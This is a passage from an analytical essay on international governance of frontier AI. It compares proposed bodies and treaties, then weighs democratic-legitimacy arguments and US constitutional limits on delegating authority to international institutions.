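A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. According to PYMNTS, LaForge and Orr put the number of leaders at more than 30 by late October. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing in the first days. The absence of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, is the most serious gap. Democracies such as Norway and Canada signed alongside non-democracies such as Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab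 Emirates. A UN institution would also be open to every member state, democratic or not.

France was not among the declaration's signatories at the launch, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reported on 24 September that it had still not signed. ChannelNews doubted that France opposed the declaration in principle and suggested that it might prefer to lead its own initiative, as it went on to do in November.

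WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, immediately welcomed the call and repeated its request to member states. But Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, told cash.ch that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the European Union and the United States could act immediately by enforcing the EU's existing legislation and the laws against computer hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This is a good argument against waiting, but it is less useful to Kenya or Singapore, which have no comparable power over the companies.

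### The Paris Call and the British G20 plan

Several governments that did not join the September appeal want to cooperate internationally through other forums. At the G7 summit that France hosted in June, President Emmanuel Macron urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and Altman called for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, SecurityWeek reported. On 23 September France convened a Security Council meeting on AI, where Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. According to ChannelNews, he also asked for evaluation and verification systems that let states check each other's commitments, common tests for loss of control, and a system for reporting incidents that affect global security. Britain prefers the G20, the group of large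 economies it chairs in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global agreement there.

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 participants, most of them by video, including leaders of eight other countries. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety, whose signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also intend to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to create ways of shutting those systems down.

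Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories, together with companies and civil society groups. The British and Japanese prime ministers and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but their countries are not on that list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions. It is still valuable that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI all signed, because the September appeal was addressed partly to companies but carried only politicians' names.

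Governments delegate nothing under the Paris Call. The evaluations build on the existing network of national institutes, and signatories have promised only to study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation. Delegation would begin if that mechanism acquired staff with a right to demand information.

### Treaties that would restrict development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, goes much further. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller runs down to 10²². Two years earlier, Trager and colleagues had suggested that states start requiring a licence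 at that upper limit. Members would also outlaw research that could lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) or that would make violations harder to detect.

Much of the plan concerns verification, because the parties would not trust one another. The coalition would track AI chips, check what their owners use them for, and supervise even fairly small clusters of them. People could keep using existing AI applications that the coalition considers safe. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that better training methods could make the agreement's limits less effective.

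Members would delegate substantial powers of both inspection and decision-making. Inspections would extend to ordinary data centres and the work of individual researchers, and a member could no longer decide by itself to resume development unless it withdrew. A democracy would restrict its own citizens' research as well as a few companies' products, which raises questions about constitutional rights that inspecting chips does not.

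Support for a milder step has grown inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to have the means to carry out a slowdown, but did not ask for one. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the message. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues from this support that politicians are the main obstacle. Critics of a slowdown usually reply that the United States could not tell whether China was complying, but the commentary rejects the view that such technical problems make coordination unworkable.

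The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* considers a conditional slowdown, in which the few states able to build the most capable systems would hold back once those systems reached agreed risk thresholds. It objects that states increasingly link AI with survival and military advantage, so restraint depends more on trust than on engineering. Part of this objection seems too strong, since states verify agreements because they do not trust each other. But good inspections would not solve the other problem it raises, that China has little reason to stop while American firms are ahead. A treaty that stopped development at the frontier would preserve the American lead, unless the United States offered something in return.

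### Joint development

Governments could also share the technology itself. The usual precedent is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954. Member states fund it roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote in its council. Its convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed a similar AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers large amounts of compute and access to advanced models to study how to make those models safe.

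The members of a CERN-style laboratory give it money and a research programme, which Bradley and Kelley classify as delegating policy implementation. They do not give it authority over anyone else's models. CERN's practice of publishing its research openly suits frontier AI poorly, because a method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and publishing it would help every developer.

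Governments would delegate far more to a joint laboratory that had a monopoly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a secure institution that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would impose a moratorium on everyone else. A government that joined would in effect halt its own companies' development of advanced AI, and its citizens would depend on the consortium's decisions about what to build and whom to give it to.

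MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) suggest a more commercial precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The United States and its allies set up Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a global system of communications satellites. Members held shares and voted in proportion to them. The United States initially held 61 percent, but important decisions also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 percent. It could therefore block such a decision but not pass one alone. The Soviet Union stayed outside for most of Intelsat's history.

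This arrangement is easier to imagine for AI than CERN's equal votes, because the United States would have a reason to join. It is less attractive for a smaller democracy, which would get access to the technology and some influence, but only in proportion to its investment. Its voters would have very little say in how the majority owner's companies behaved outside the project.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

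China announced the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it. It has 38 founding countries. The best available account of its purpose is *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*, a critical column in Prothom Alo by a former international official who supervised the drafting of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The organisation aims to increase international cooperation and make it easier for developing countries to create and use AI, and it will invest in infrastructure and transfer technology. All the founding members belong to the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China has put about $1.5 trillion into construction contracts and investment since 2013.

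So far the organisation's work is mostly policy implementation, closer to that of a development bank than a safety regulator. The columnist complains that the world most needs rules and accountability, which the organisation seems unlikely to provide. The columnist still expects China to use it to lead the writing of global AI rules, citing the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as evidence that Beijing can build lasting institutions.

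The organisation may appeal to countries that other bodies have left out. The Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD launched in 2020, is open to any state that endorses the OECD's AI principles, but many states had no part in writing them. The United States is building its own groups, such as Pax Silica, and is preparing to press their members to choose a side, according to Reuters reporting cited in the column. A democracy in Africa or South Asia may therefore have to choose between access to Chinese infrastructure and membership of an American group before either side offers it much protection from dangerous models.

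### One agency or several

In 2023 the search was mostly for a single institution. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that this search had faded by March 2024 because AI raised too many different problems, involved too many kinds of actors and divided the great powers too deeply. By then, many experts expected overlapping institutions, each responsible for particular uses or effects of AI. The Stubb and Støre call has since revived the idea of one central body, although it also asks governments to build on what already exists.

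The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, written after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, favours a network of national and independent institutes that develop methods together without a central authority. It compares this network to the internet, which is resilient because no single body controls it. Turbov's *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) also sees a distributed system emerging, from forums that work on the same problems without requiring uniform rules, and considers it better suited to AI's risks.

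A network can start with the governments that are willing, and it survives if one of them leaves. It also keeps apart powers that constitutional democracies usually separate at home. An agency that wrote the safety standards, inspected the labs and ruled on violations would be judging its own work. Mingyan Liu objected that the American order puts the director of the National Security Agency in a similar position. Trager and colleagues describe how the timber trade avoids this problem. The Forest Stewardship Council sets the standards, more than 40 organisations certify forests under them, and a separate body checks the certifiers.

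But fragmentation causes problems. The Atlantic Council itself complains that governments, companies and researchers are each developing their own methods, which makes their results hard to compare. When there are several bodies, each may also leave a gap because it expects another to fill it, and a national parliament will struggle to follow the work of all of them. Rival American and Chinese groups could write incompatible standards and treat acceptance of them as a test of loyalty.

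How much it matters to have several bodies depends on their function. Two scientific panels that disagree may even be useful, because readers can compare their evidence. Two sets of testing standards mean extra work for developers, but a model that passes both is probably no less safe. If only some countries enforce a limit on training, however, developers can move, and the countries that comply give up the benefits of that training without getting the protection. The case for a single body is therefore strongest for compute verification and orders to halt a model, which are also the functions where a bad decision by that body would do the most harm. For assessment, testing and incident reports, several bodies with compatible methods seem sufficient, and governments have already begun to build them.

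The table compares the designs by the authority each body would receive. A dash means that the design, as described above, does not include that authority.

| Design | Regulatory | Monitoring | Licensing, halting and enforcement | Research and policy implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Writes minimum standards | Audits states, and companies only on request or through shared data | Certifies states; members restrict trade | Helps states build up their regulators |
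| IAEA-style agency, as OpenAI's leaders outlined it | Applies safety standards | Inspects systems and requires audits | Restricts deployment | – |
| Institution in the Stubb and Støre call | Sets standards | Enables verification, in a form still to be negotiated | Convenes states, with no power to halt | – |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Applies limits fixed in the treaty | Tracks chips and checks their use | Members ban large training runs and some research | – |
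| Joint laboratory like CERN | – | – | None, unless members also ban rival projects | Runs shared research |
| Joint venture like Intelsat | – | – | – | Builds and operates shared systems |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Possible future role in writing rules | – | – | Invests in infrastructure and transfers technology |

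## Whether delegation weakens or strengthens democracy

Most of these designs would move some decisions from officials whom voters can remove to officials whom they cannot. Critics of international organisations count any such transfer as a loss for democracy. Their opponents reply that the effect depends on how well a country governs itself without the organisation, since voters may also have little control over their own government or a powerful domestic industry.

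### The sceptical argument

Dahl (1999), in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?*, concluded that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". The American legal scholars Jeremy Rabkin and Jed Rubenfeld have made related arguments. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2009), in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, summarise all three critics before answering them. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

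1. Rule over a people is legitimate only if that people controls those who make the rules, mainly through elections and open lawmaking.
2. International organisations largely escape this control. Dahl points to their bureaucratic character, their separation from domestic institutions and the absence of ordinary citizens. Rabkin adds that elites set their agendas and that voters never explicitly gave them their powers.
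3. A state that delegates takes authority away from institutions that its voters do control.
4. Delegation therefore costs democracy, whatever else it achieves.

Rubenfeld contrasts international organisations, which he calls "bureaucratic, diplomatic, technocratic—everything but democratic", with the US Constitution, which Americans adopted through popular deliberation and consent. Critics also warn that the loss of democratic control can grow, because international legal processes may gradually extend a treaty's commitments without new ratification. American conservatives mostly fear judges and activists who import foreign standards. Critics on the left worry more about corporations, which they accuse of using the WTO to protect profits at the expense of health and safety.

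The usual defence of international organisations accepts Dahl's argument but says that their benefits outweigh the loss of democracy, because no state can slow global warming or regulate multinational companies alone. Someone who fears a catastrophe from AI may find that sufficient. But Dahl's conclusion is about the organisations, and it does not follow that their member states become less democratic. Supreme courts and central banks are not democracies either, and few people think that a country must abolish them to be democratic.

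### Democracy as more than participation

Keohane and colleagues build their reply on this comparison with courts and central banks. By democracy they mean a whole people's capacity to govern itself over the long term, after careful thought. In their view, critics of international organisations commit three fallacies:

- They assume that democracy requires unrestricted sovereignty. But sovereignty includes the power to make binding agreements, through which a state gives up some discretion at home and gains influence over what other states do. A country that refuses ever to delegate narrows its own voters' choices.
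- They assume that national institutions already meet high democratic standards. Elections and legislatures have biases and weaknesses of their own, and an international organisation may correct some of them.
- They equate democracy with as much direct participation as possible. Constitutional democracies deliberately keep many decisions away from simple majorities, for example to protect minorities.

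In September 2026, Britain's Parliament had given away none of its sovereignty over AI testing, but it had no power to restore its own institute's access to American models.

Keohane and colleagues judge an organisation by comparing membership with existing domestic practice in four respects: control over factions, protection of individual and minority rights, the quality of public deliberation, and citizen participation. An organisation that reduces participation can still pass if it does enough good in the other three. They give no formula for weighing the four respects, so two people could apply the test to the same organisation and disagree.

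Keohane and colleagues use trade as their main example of control over factions. A tariff brings a few producers a large and certain gain, while millions of consumers each pay a little more and rarely organise against it. Congress raised American tariffs to a record level in 1930, but from 1934 the United States negotiated reciprocal reductions. This gave exporters a reason to lobby against protection and gave the president, who has a national constituency, control of the agenda. Keohane and colleagues argue that the WTO and its predecessor later reinforced this system.

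They cite the European Court of Human Rights as an international body that protects rights. It had issued more than 8,000 judgments since 1960 and found for the plaintiff in 80 percent of cases. They also describe how the UN Security Council failed to protect rights after the attacks of September 2001, when it required states to freeze the assets of suspected supporters of terrorism, whom a committee listed in closed proceedings. In Europe, about 450 people and institutions had their assets frozen without the usual chance to confront the evidence against them. Their best example of an international body improving public deliberation is the IPCC, which gives governments and the public a survey of climate research that few countries could produce alone.

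None of this is meant to justify rule by experts, even benevolent ones. Keohane and colleagues say it would be undemocratic for an international elite to keep overriding a public that is well informed, respects rights and has fair representation. They think American membership in the WTO passes this test because Congress approved it in 1994 after extensive debate, and because Robert Dole, whom they describe as an opponent of membership, lost the 1996 presidential election. The vote in Congress is good evidence of consent, but the election is poor evidence because people had many other reasons to vote against Dole.

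The last part of their article considers when international organisations are likely to benefit democracy. Their broad proposition is that states will use more participatory methods for issues on which the public is highly organised and attentive, and more insulated institutions for the rest. Electorates tend to keep taxes, welfare and immigration under national control, but they accept specialised bodies for central banking and technical regulation, both at home and abroad. Keohane and colleagues then offer three conjectures:

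- An organisation is more likely to strengthen democracy if countries with well-functioning constitutional democracy predominate in it.
- An organisation that involves civil society groups can create new forms of participation, which may partly compensate for those that citizens lose.
- Small, homogeneous countries may lose more participation than large, diverse ones, because their governments start out closer to the people. But they may also gain the most in control over factions and protection of rights.

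The broad proposition fits some AI safety functions better than others. Testing methods look like technical regulation, but a decision to halt a model that millions of people use would attract as much attention as a tax. The conjecture about democratic members is a problem for any body open to every state. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) counts 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, using scores from the research project Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem).

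### The dispute over capture

In *Multilateralism and Democracy*, Gartzke and Naoi (2011) reject both this definition of democracy and much of the evidence. They consider representation the defining attribute of democracy. Protection of minorities and good deliberation are valuable, but other actors and systems of government can provide them too. Even if democracy and international organisations both improve government, it does not follow that the organisations improve democracy. Anyone who wants to limit representation should therefore show that the benefit cannot be obtained in other ways and that it outweighs the loss.

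Gartzke and Naoi's objection about special interests is more damaging. Groups that have captured a national government will try to capture international organisations too, and most of these organisations have no competitive elections in which voters can punish corrupt officials. They cite research showing that contributions from private financial institutions heavily influenced how American legislators voted on IMF funding. Other studies examine how governments used foreign aid to buy votes in the United Nations and the International Whaling Commission. An effective organisation may be at greater risk than a weak one, because powerful interests gain more by obstructing or co-opting a body that threatens them.

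Gartzke and Naoi also dispute the trade example. The 1934 American law authorised the president to sign bilateral agreements, so it did not begin as a multilateral effort. It also strengthened exporters, themselves an organised interest, and benefited consumers only as a by-product.

Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2011), in *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics*, reply that Gartzke and Naoi confuse representation with participation. In their 2009 article, they called popular participation one value among several, and Gartzke and Naoi quoted the sentence as if it were about representation. Limits on participation can make a government more representative if they stop a well-organised minority from getting its way at everyone else's expense. On exporters, Keohane and colleagues follow James Madison, who counted a group as a faction only if its aims conflicted with other people's rights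 or with the lasting interests of the community. Exporters who want lower tariffs are selfish, but they are not a faction in this sense if lower tariffs benefit the country.

The reply is convincing about representation, but it doesn't answer the objection about the 1934 law. Madison's definition is also less helpful when people disagree about the community's interests, as they do about how fast to develop AI. Keohane and colleagues largely concede the objection about capture, which they call the most important one their critics make. They say researchers still need to find out when international organisations are more open to pressure from special interests than established democracies acting alone.

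### Evidence on democratic backsliding

*Eroding Democracy from the Outside In*, a book manuscript by Meyerrose, examines whether democracies that join more of the powerful international organisations later become less democratic. It covers 81 countries that were at least minimally democratic in 1996 and follows them until 2022. From a dataset of 76 organisations, Meyerrose counts each country's memberships in three overlapping groups: organisations with above-average pooling, those that give above-average authority to independent staff or courts, and those that cover an above-average number of policy areas. The outcome is the change in V-Dem's liberal democracy index over the following five years. This index measures individual rights, the rule of law and checks on the executive. The models account for income, growth, political polarisation, internal conflict and whether democracy was already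 declining, among other factors.

Among old and new democracies together, countries that belonged to more high-pooling organisations were more likely to see democracy decline. For organisations with independent authority or a broad scope, the five-year result was statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level only among newer democracies. When Meyerrose added 19 long-established democracies, such as Norway and the United States, the five-year result was significant only at the 90 percent level, but the seven-year result was significant at the 95 percent level.

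Membership in high-pooling organisations preceded weaker checks on the executive on all five measures in Meyerrose's study. Meyerrose argues that this happens because presidents and ministers make binding decisions at international meetings with little supervision from their legislatures. The finding complicates the argument of Keohane and colleagues, who count a stronger executive as an advantage in trade policy. It also casts doubt on the idea that an AI agency would be safer for democracy if run by a council of government ministers rather than independent staff. A council would keep elected governments in charge, but it may weaken their parliaments.

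The results also varied by subject. Organisations with authority over trade, welfare, development, military cooperation or foreign policy were associated with backsliding, while those dealing with health, energy, education, culture or transport had no significant effect. A scientific panel on AI or a system for sharing incident reports probably belongs in the second, more technical group. Compute verification and orders to halt a model belong in the first group because they affect military and economic policy.

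The direction of these results is more credible than their size. Meyerrose interprets the largest estimate as a fall of 0.37 points on the index for each additional membership, but the steepest five-year fall in the sample was 0.35. Countries also choose which organisations to join, and the models may omit a factor that makes countries more likely both to join and to backslide. When Meyerrose included autocracies and measured the level of democracy instead of changes in it, membership was associated with more democracy. The evidence is a good reason to strengthen parliamentary control over an AI body, but it does not show that one more membership would seriously harm an established democracy.

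### Legitimacy without a global democracy

An international body might deserve support even if it does nothing for democracy at home. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when such an institution has the right to make rules and seek compliance with them. They argue that the consent of states is not enough, because many governments oppress their own people and so have no legitimacy to confer. The consent of democracies counts for more, but weak states often have little choice but to join, and officials make many decisions that voters authorised only in name. Global democracy is not achievable, because no worldwide public debates common problems and agrees on how to decide them.

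Buchanan and Keohane still presume that an institution is illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. They add three criteria:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security.
- Comparative benefit: it provides benefits that states could not otherwise obtain, and no feasible alternative would provide significantly more.
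- Institutional integrity: its conduct does not differ grossly from its own procedures and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food Program for Iraq did badly here. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and UN overseers did not follow the prescribed procedures for accountability.

These criteria are matters of degree, and an institution that falls short on one may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. For AI, comparative benefit is probably the hardest to show. An international inspectorate would have to catch mistakes that a good national inspectorate would miss, or reach companies that no national inspectorate can.

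Buchanan and Keohane also require accountability, which means that someone has standards for judging the institution, information about what it does, and the ability to penalize it when it fails. The World Bank has long been accountable in this sense, but mainly to its largest donors. Outsiders must therefore be able to contest the terms of accountability, including who holds the institution to account and whose interests they represent. An AI agency that answered only to the United States and China would fail this requirement, however closely the two governments watched it. For outsiders to contest these terms, an institution must publicly justify its important decisions and give its critics the information they need. If it persistently refuses, Buchanan and Keohane presume that it is illegitimate.

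### Whether an AI body would check the companies

Factions are the first consideration in applying the four-part test to AI. Political scientists expect capture when a policy's benefits are immediate and go to a few, while its harms are uncertain, distant and spread over many people. AI development fits this description well because a company that releases a model early gains customers at once, while the danger falls on a large public and may never materialise.

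*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) points out that large technology companies have the money and expertise to promote their preferences when officials write rules. It reports early signs that companies and other non-state groups had gained access to the work on AI at the OECD and the European Union, but leaves open how far the companies' greater resources bias the results. By 2026 the companies' access was obvious. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) describes the June G7 summit as a table set for heads of state and technology executives while the rest of the world looked on. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, whose members include American technology companies.

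But the test compares an international body with national government, where AI companies are also influential. The White House accord lets these companies hire their own auditors. An international body would include governments that host no major developer and have less reason to protect one.

Delegation might also deprive the companies of a useful argument, as the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, suggest in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They call "If we slow down, China wins" the main argument that American labs and officials use against binding regulation. A reliable agreement with China would make that argument much harder to use, somewhat as reciprocal trade deals weakened the case for tariffs.

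AI companies will act as a faction in Madison's sense on some issues but not others. A developer may lobby for mandatory tests because it already runs them, and this serves its own interest and perhaps the public's too. If it lobbies for a licence that only its smaller rivals would struggle to afford, it is much closer to a faction. The risk of capture also depends on the body's task. A standards body is especially exposed, because it needs the companies' expertise and a small change of wording can save them a great deal of money. Inspectors who count chips make fewer judgements that a company could influence.

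### What secrecy does to rights and deliberation

An international body could improve public debate about AI most easily through scientific assessment. The UN's scientific panel, which has 40 members from different disciplines and regions, published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, as Finlay reports. A parliament in a country without its own AI institute can use such work to question its government and AI companies.

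Secrecy makes this harder for other functions. Companies protect their training methods, and governments classify findings that could help someone build a weapon. Inspectors might conclude that a model is dangerous and be unable to tell the public why. Keohane and colleagues rely heavily on publicity to correct bad decisions. In 1991 a trade panel ruled against an American law that protected dolphins from tuna fishing, and protests by environmentalists kept the ruling from taking effect. People can protest like this only if they know what the body decided and why.

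Public knowledge of AI testing is already limited at home. The American government uses a classified process to decide which models its testing order covers. An international body that published its methods, the number of models it examined and a short reason for each decision would tell Americans more than they know now, even if it kept the technical details secret. It could also tell them less if it applied its strictest member's secrecy rules to everything it received.

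Secret evidence matters more when the body acts against particular people or companies. The Security Council's blacklist shows that an international committee can impose penalties in a way that many national constitutions would not allow a government to. An order to halt a model, or to bar a researcher from using large amounts of compute, could be a penalty of the same kind, while publishing a scientific report carries almost no such risk.

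### What citizens would lose

How much participation citizens lose depends heavily on where they live. American voters elect the government that, in June 2026, caused Anthropic to switch off two models within days. They would lose meaningful influence if an international body took over that power. Norwegian and Kenyan voters have no such power over an American lab, and a seat on an international body would give their governments some influence for the first time. For frontier AI, whether a country is home to the developers probably matters more than its size, although Keohane and colleagues expected small countries to have the most participation to lose. Small countries would still lose some control if the body's standards prevented them from setting stricter rules for their own markets.

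Opinion polls suggest that Americans want AI regulation but disagree about who should be in charge of it. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten consider it urgent for the government to pursue regulation. In one survey, Americans trusted independent experts to set limits on AI more than they trusted the federal government or the industry. Democrats and independents trusted the federal government significantly less, which Rose attributes to the Republican majorities in Washington.

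This is only indirect evidence about international oversight. People who trust independent experts might well accept an international panel of scientists but feel differently about foreign inspectors in American data centres, or about an order from abroad to withdraw a model they use every day. Support for regulation by one's own government does not show whether people would accept either of these.

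### A global citizens' assembly

Landemore and Tang want to give citizens a direct part in deciding how fast frontier AI should develop. They compare the race between labs, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, a game theory problem drawn from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in place. Each would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but will settle for the hare if the others seem likely to leave. In AI, the stag stands for development slow enough to be safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

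If this is right, governments and labs need assurance more than coercion. Landemore and Tang say assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators engaged by the labs and applying the labs' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments.

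A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had described a process in three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do. This produces a first draft within months.
2. People discuss and revise the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, send their results to a global assembly. The United Nations would convene it, and it could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

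The final text would not bind states. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. Large-scale consultation is feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week, and in 2022 Meta held online deliberations with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries.

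The assembly's ability to slow AI development depends on whether governments are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate if the others will. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more to each side than a lead that might ruin everyone, but that is true only for governments that take the danger seriously. Assurance would not change the behavior of a government that would rather lead alone than slow down together, because it would break the agreement even if it trusted everyone else to keep it.

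The sceptical argument also applies to the assembly. Its members might resemble the world's population much more closely than diplomats do, but voters could neither elect nor remove them. Landemore concedes that the first stage has further problems, because chatbot users do not represent humanity and a few labs control the models that would summarise their answers. The Economist compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Companies that the process was supposed to restrain would thus shape its first draft. Weinberg (2026) argues more generally that democratic institutions cannot yet govern deliberation that relies on AI.

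In 2021 a global assembly of 100 people, chosen by lot, wrote a declaration on the future of the planet and presented it at a UN climate conference. The UN Secretary-General praised the initiative, but Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026) acknowledges that the declaration had no effect and blames the politicians who ignored it. An AI assembly without binding powers could easily be ignored too.

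Fortune (2023) published an earlier proposal in which a global assembly would agree on the limits of AI and a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies would work out specific policies. Ordinary people are well placed to say how much risk they will accept and for what benefit. But they cannot tell whether someone is hiding a training run in a data centre, so an assembly could act as a witness only if it relied on technical inspectors, and the rival governments would have to trust those inspectors too.

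Citizens could also take part without a new institution. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN dialogue on the subject. This resembles Keohane and colleagues' suggestion that civil society could partly make up for lost participation. Citizens would gain some influence over what governments discuss, but no vote on what an international body decides.

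## What national constitutions allow

A government may be convinced that an AI body would strengthen its democracy and still lack the legal power to join on the terms offered. There are three separate questions:

- May the state join at all?
- Who has to approve: the president or prime minister, a simple majority in parliament, a much larger majority, or the voters?
- Do the body's decisions take effect at home by themselves, or only after a further national act, such as a statute?

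Few democracies forbid joining an international body outright, and joining a purely advisory panel raises almost no constitutional difficulty. Most disputes are about whether a body's vote can change what a company may lawfully do under domestic law.

### How the United States approves an agreement

The United States can enter an international agreement in three ways:

- Treaty: the president submits the text to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators voting must consent. The House of Representatives has no vote.
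- Congressional-executive agreement: a majority in each house approves the text, as for an ordinary statute.
- Sole executive agreement: the president concludes it without Congress, relying on the president's own constitutional powers.

*Presidential Power over International Law* (Hathaway 2009) finds that presidents acting alone now make the vast majority of American international agreements, through a process almost completely hidden from outsiders. Congress yielded this power over more than a century. A president could probably join an exchange of AI test results this way. Foreign inspections of private sites or new duties for AI companies would need approval from Congress or the Senate, because a president cannot impose them alone.

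The choice of procedure also affects who controls the policy. Ginsburg, in *International Delegation and State Disaggregation*, points out that delegation can shift power from the legislature to the president, who negotiates the agreement and is better placed to monitor it afterwards. Legislators can at best approve what the president has already agreed. Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, therefore recommends greater use of congressional-executive agreements, so that the people who pass domestic laws also approve international ones. Some constitutional lawyers doubt that these agreements can replace treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. That requirement would be a major obstacle to an AI treaty, since 34 senators could block it.

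The powers of the individual states are less of an obstacle. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a treaty on migratory birds after a lower court had held that Congress could not regulate their hunting by statute. An AI treaty could likewise override conflicting laws in California or Illinois.

### Objections to giving away federal power

The American constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let others fill in the details of a law only if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court adopted this test in 1928 and used it to strike down two laws in 1935, but none since. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a fund for telephone and internet services. A private company helps to run the fund, but the Federal Communications Commission, a government agency, has the final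 say over the company's work.

Scholars disagree about whether courts should treat international delegations as leniently as domestic ones. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that they should, because most international delegations are fairly narrow and extra judicial hurdles would prevent Congress and the president from solving problems that need cooperation. Importantly for AI, it concedes that a court might reasonably find that an international body has no intelligible principle to follow if a majority of members can amend its treaty without any constraint.

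The note also describes the stricter positions it opposes. Julian Ku wants a stronger nondelegation doctrine for international bodies and an especially clear statement from Congress before their decisions count as American law. Curtis Bradley wants courts to presume that such decisions have no direct effect in domestic law. Edward Swaine is more sympathetic to delegation because international bodies can disperse power much as federalism does. Ku and Bradley have the better argument about clarity, because a company should be able to tell from American law whether an international body's decision binds it. Congress could meet that concern by drafting clearly, without banning delegation.

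Another objection rests on the constitution's Appointments Clause, under which the president appoints senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president, the courts or heads of departments appoint junior ones. John Yoo argued in 1998 that the Chemical Weapons Convention violated this clause because its inspectors would exercise power in the United States without being appointed this way. The objection is weaker if inspectors only observe and report, while American officials deal with anyone who refuses them entry. It would be much stronger against foreign staff who could deny an American company a licence to train a model.

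Congress would have to legislate carefully even for a purely American licensing scheme. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that no federal agency has specific authority over AI capabilities. It concludes that licensing would undoubtedly fall under the major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of their own powers. An agency that tried to apply an international body's rules under an old, general statute would probably lose in court.

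### When an international decision becomes American law

The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had violated the rights of 51 named Mexican nationals by not telling them that they could ask their consulate for help. The court also held that American courts had to review the convictions, even where state rules said the prisoners had raised the matter too late. José Ernesto Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder, asked for that review. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that state courts would give effect to the ruling.

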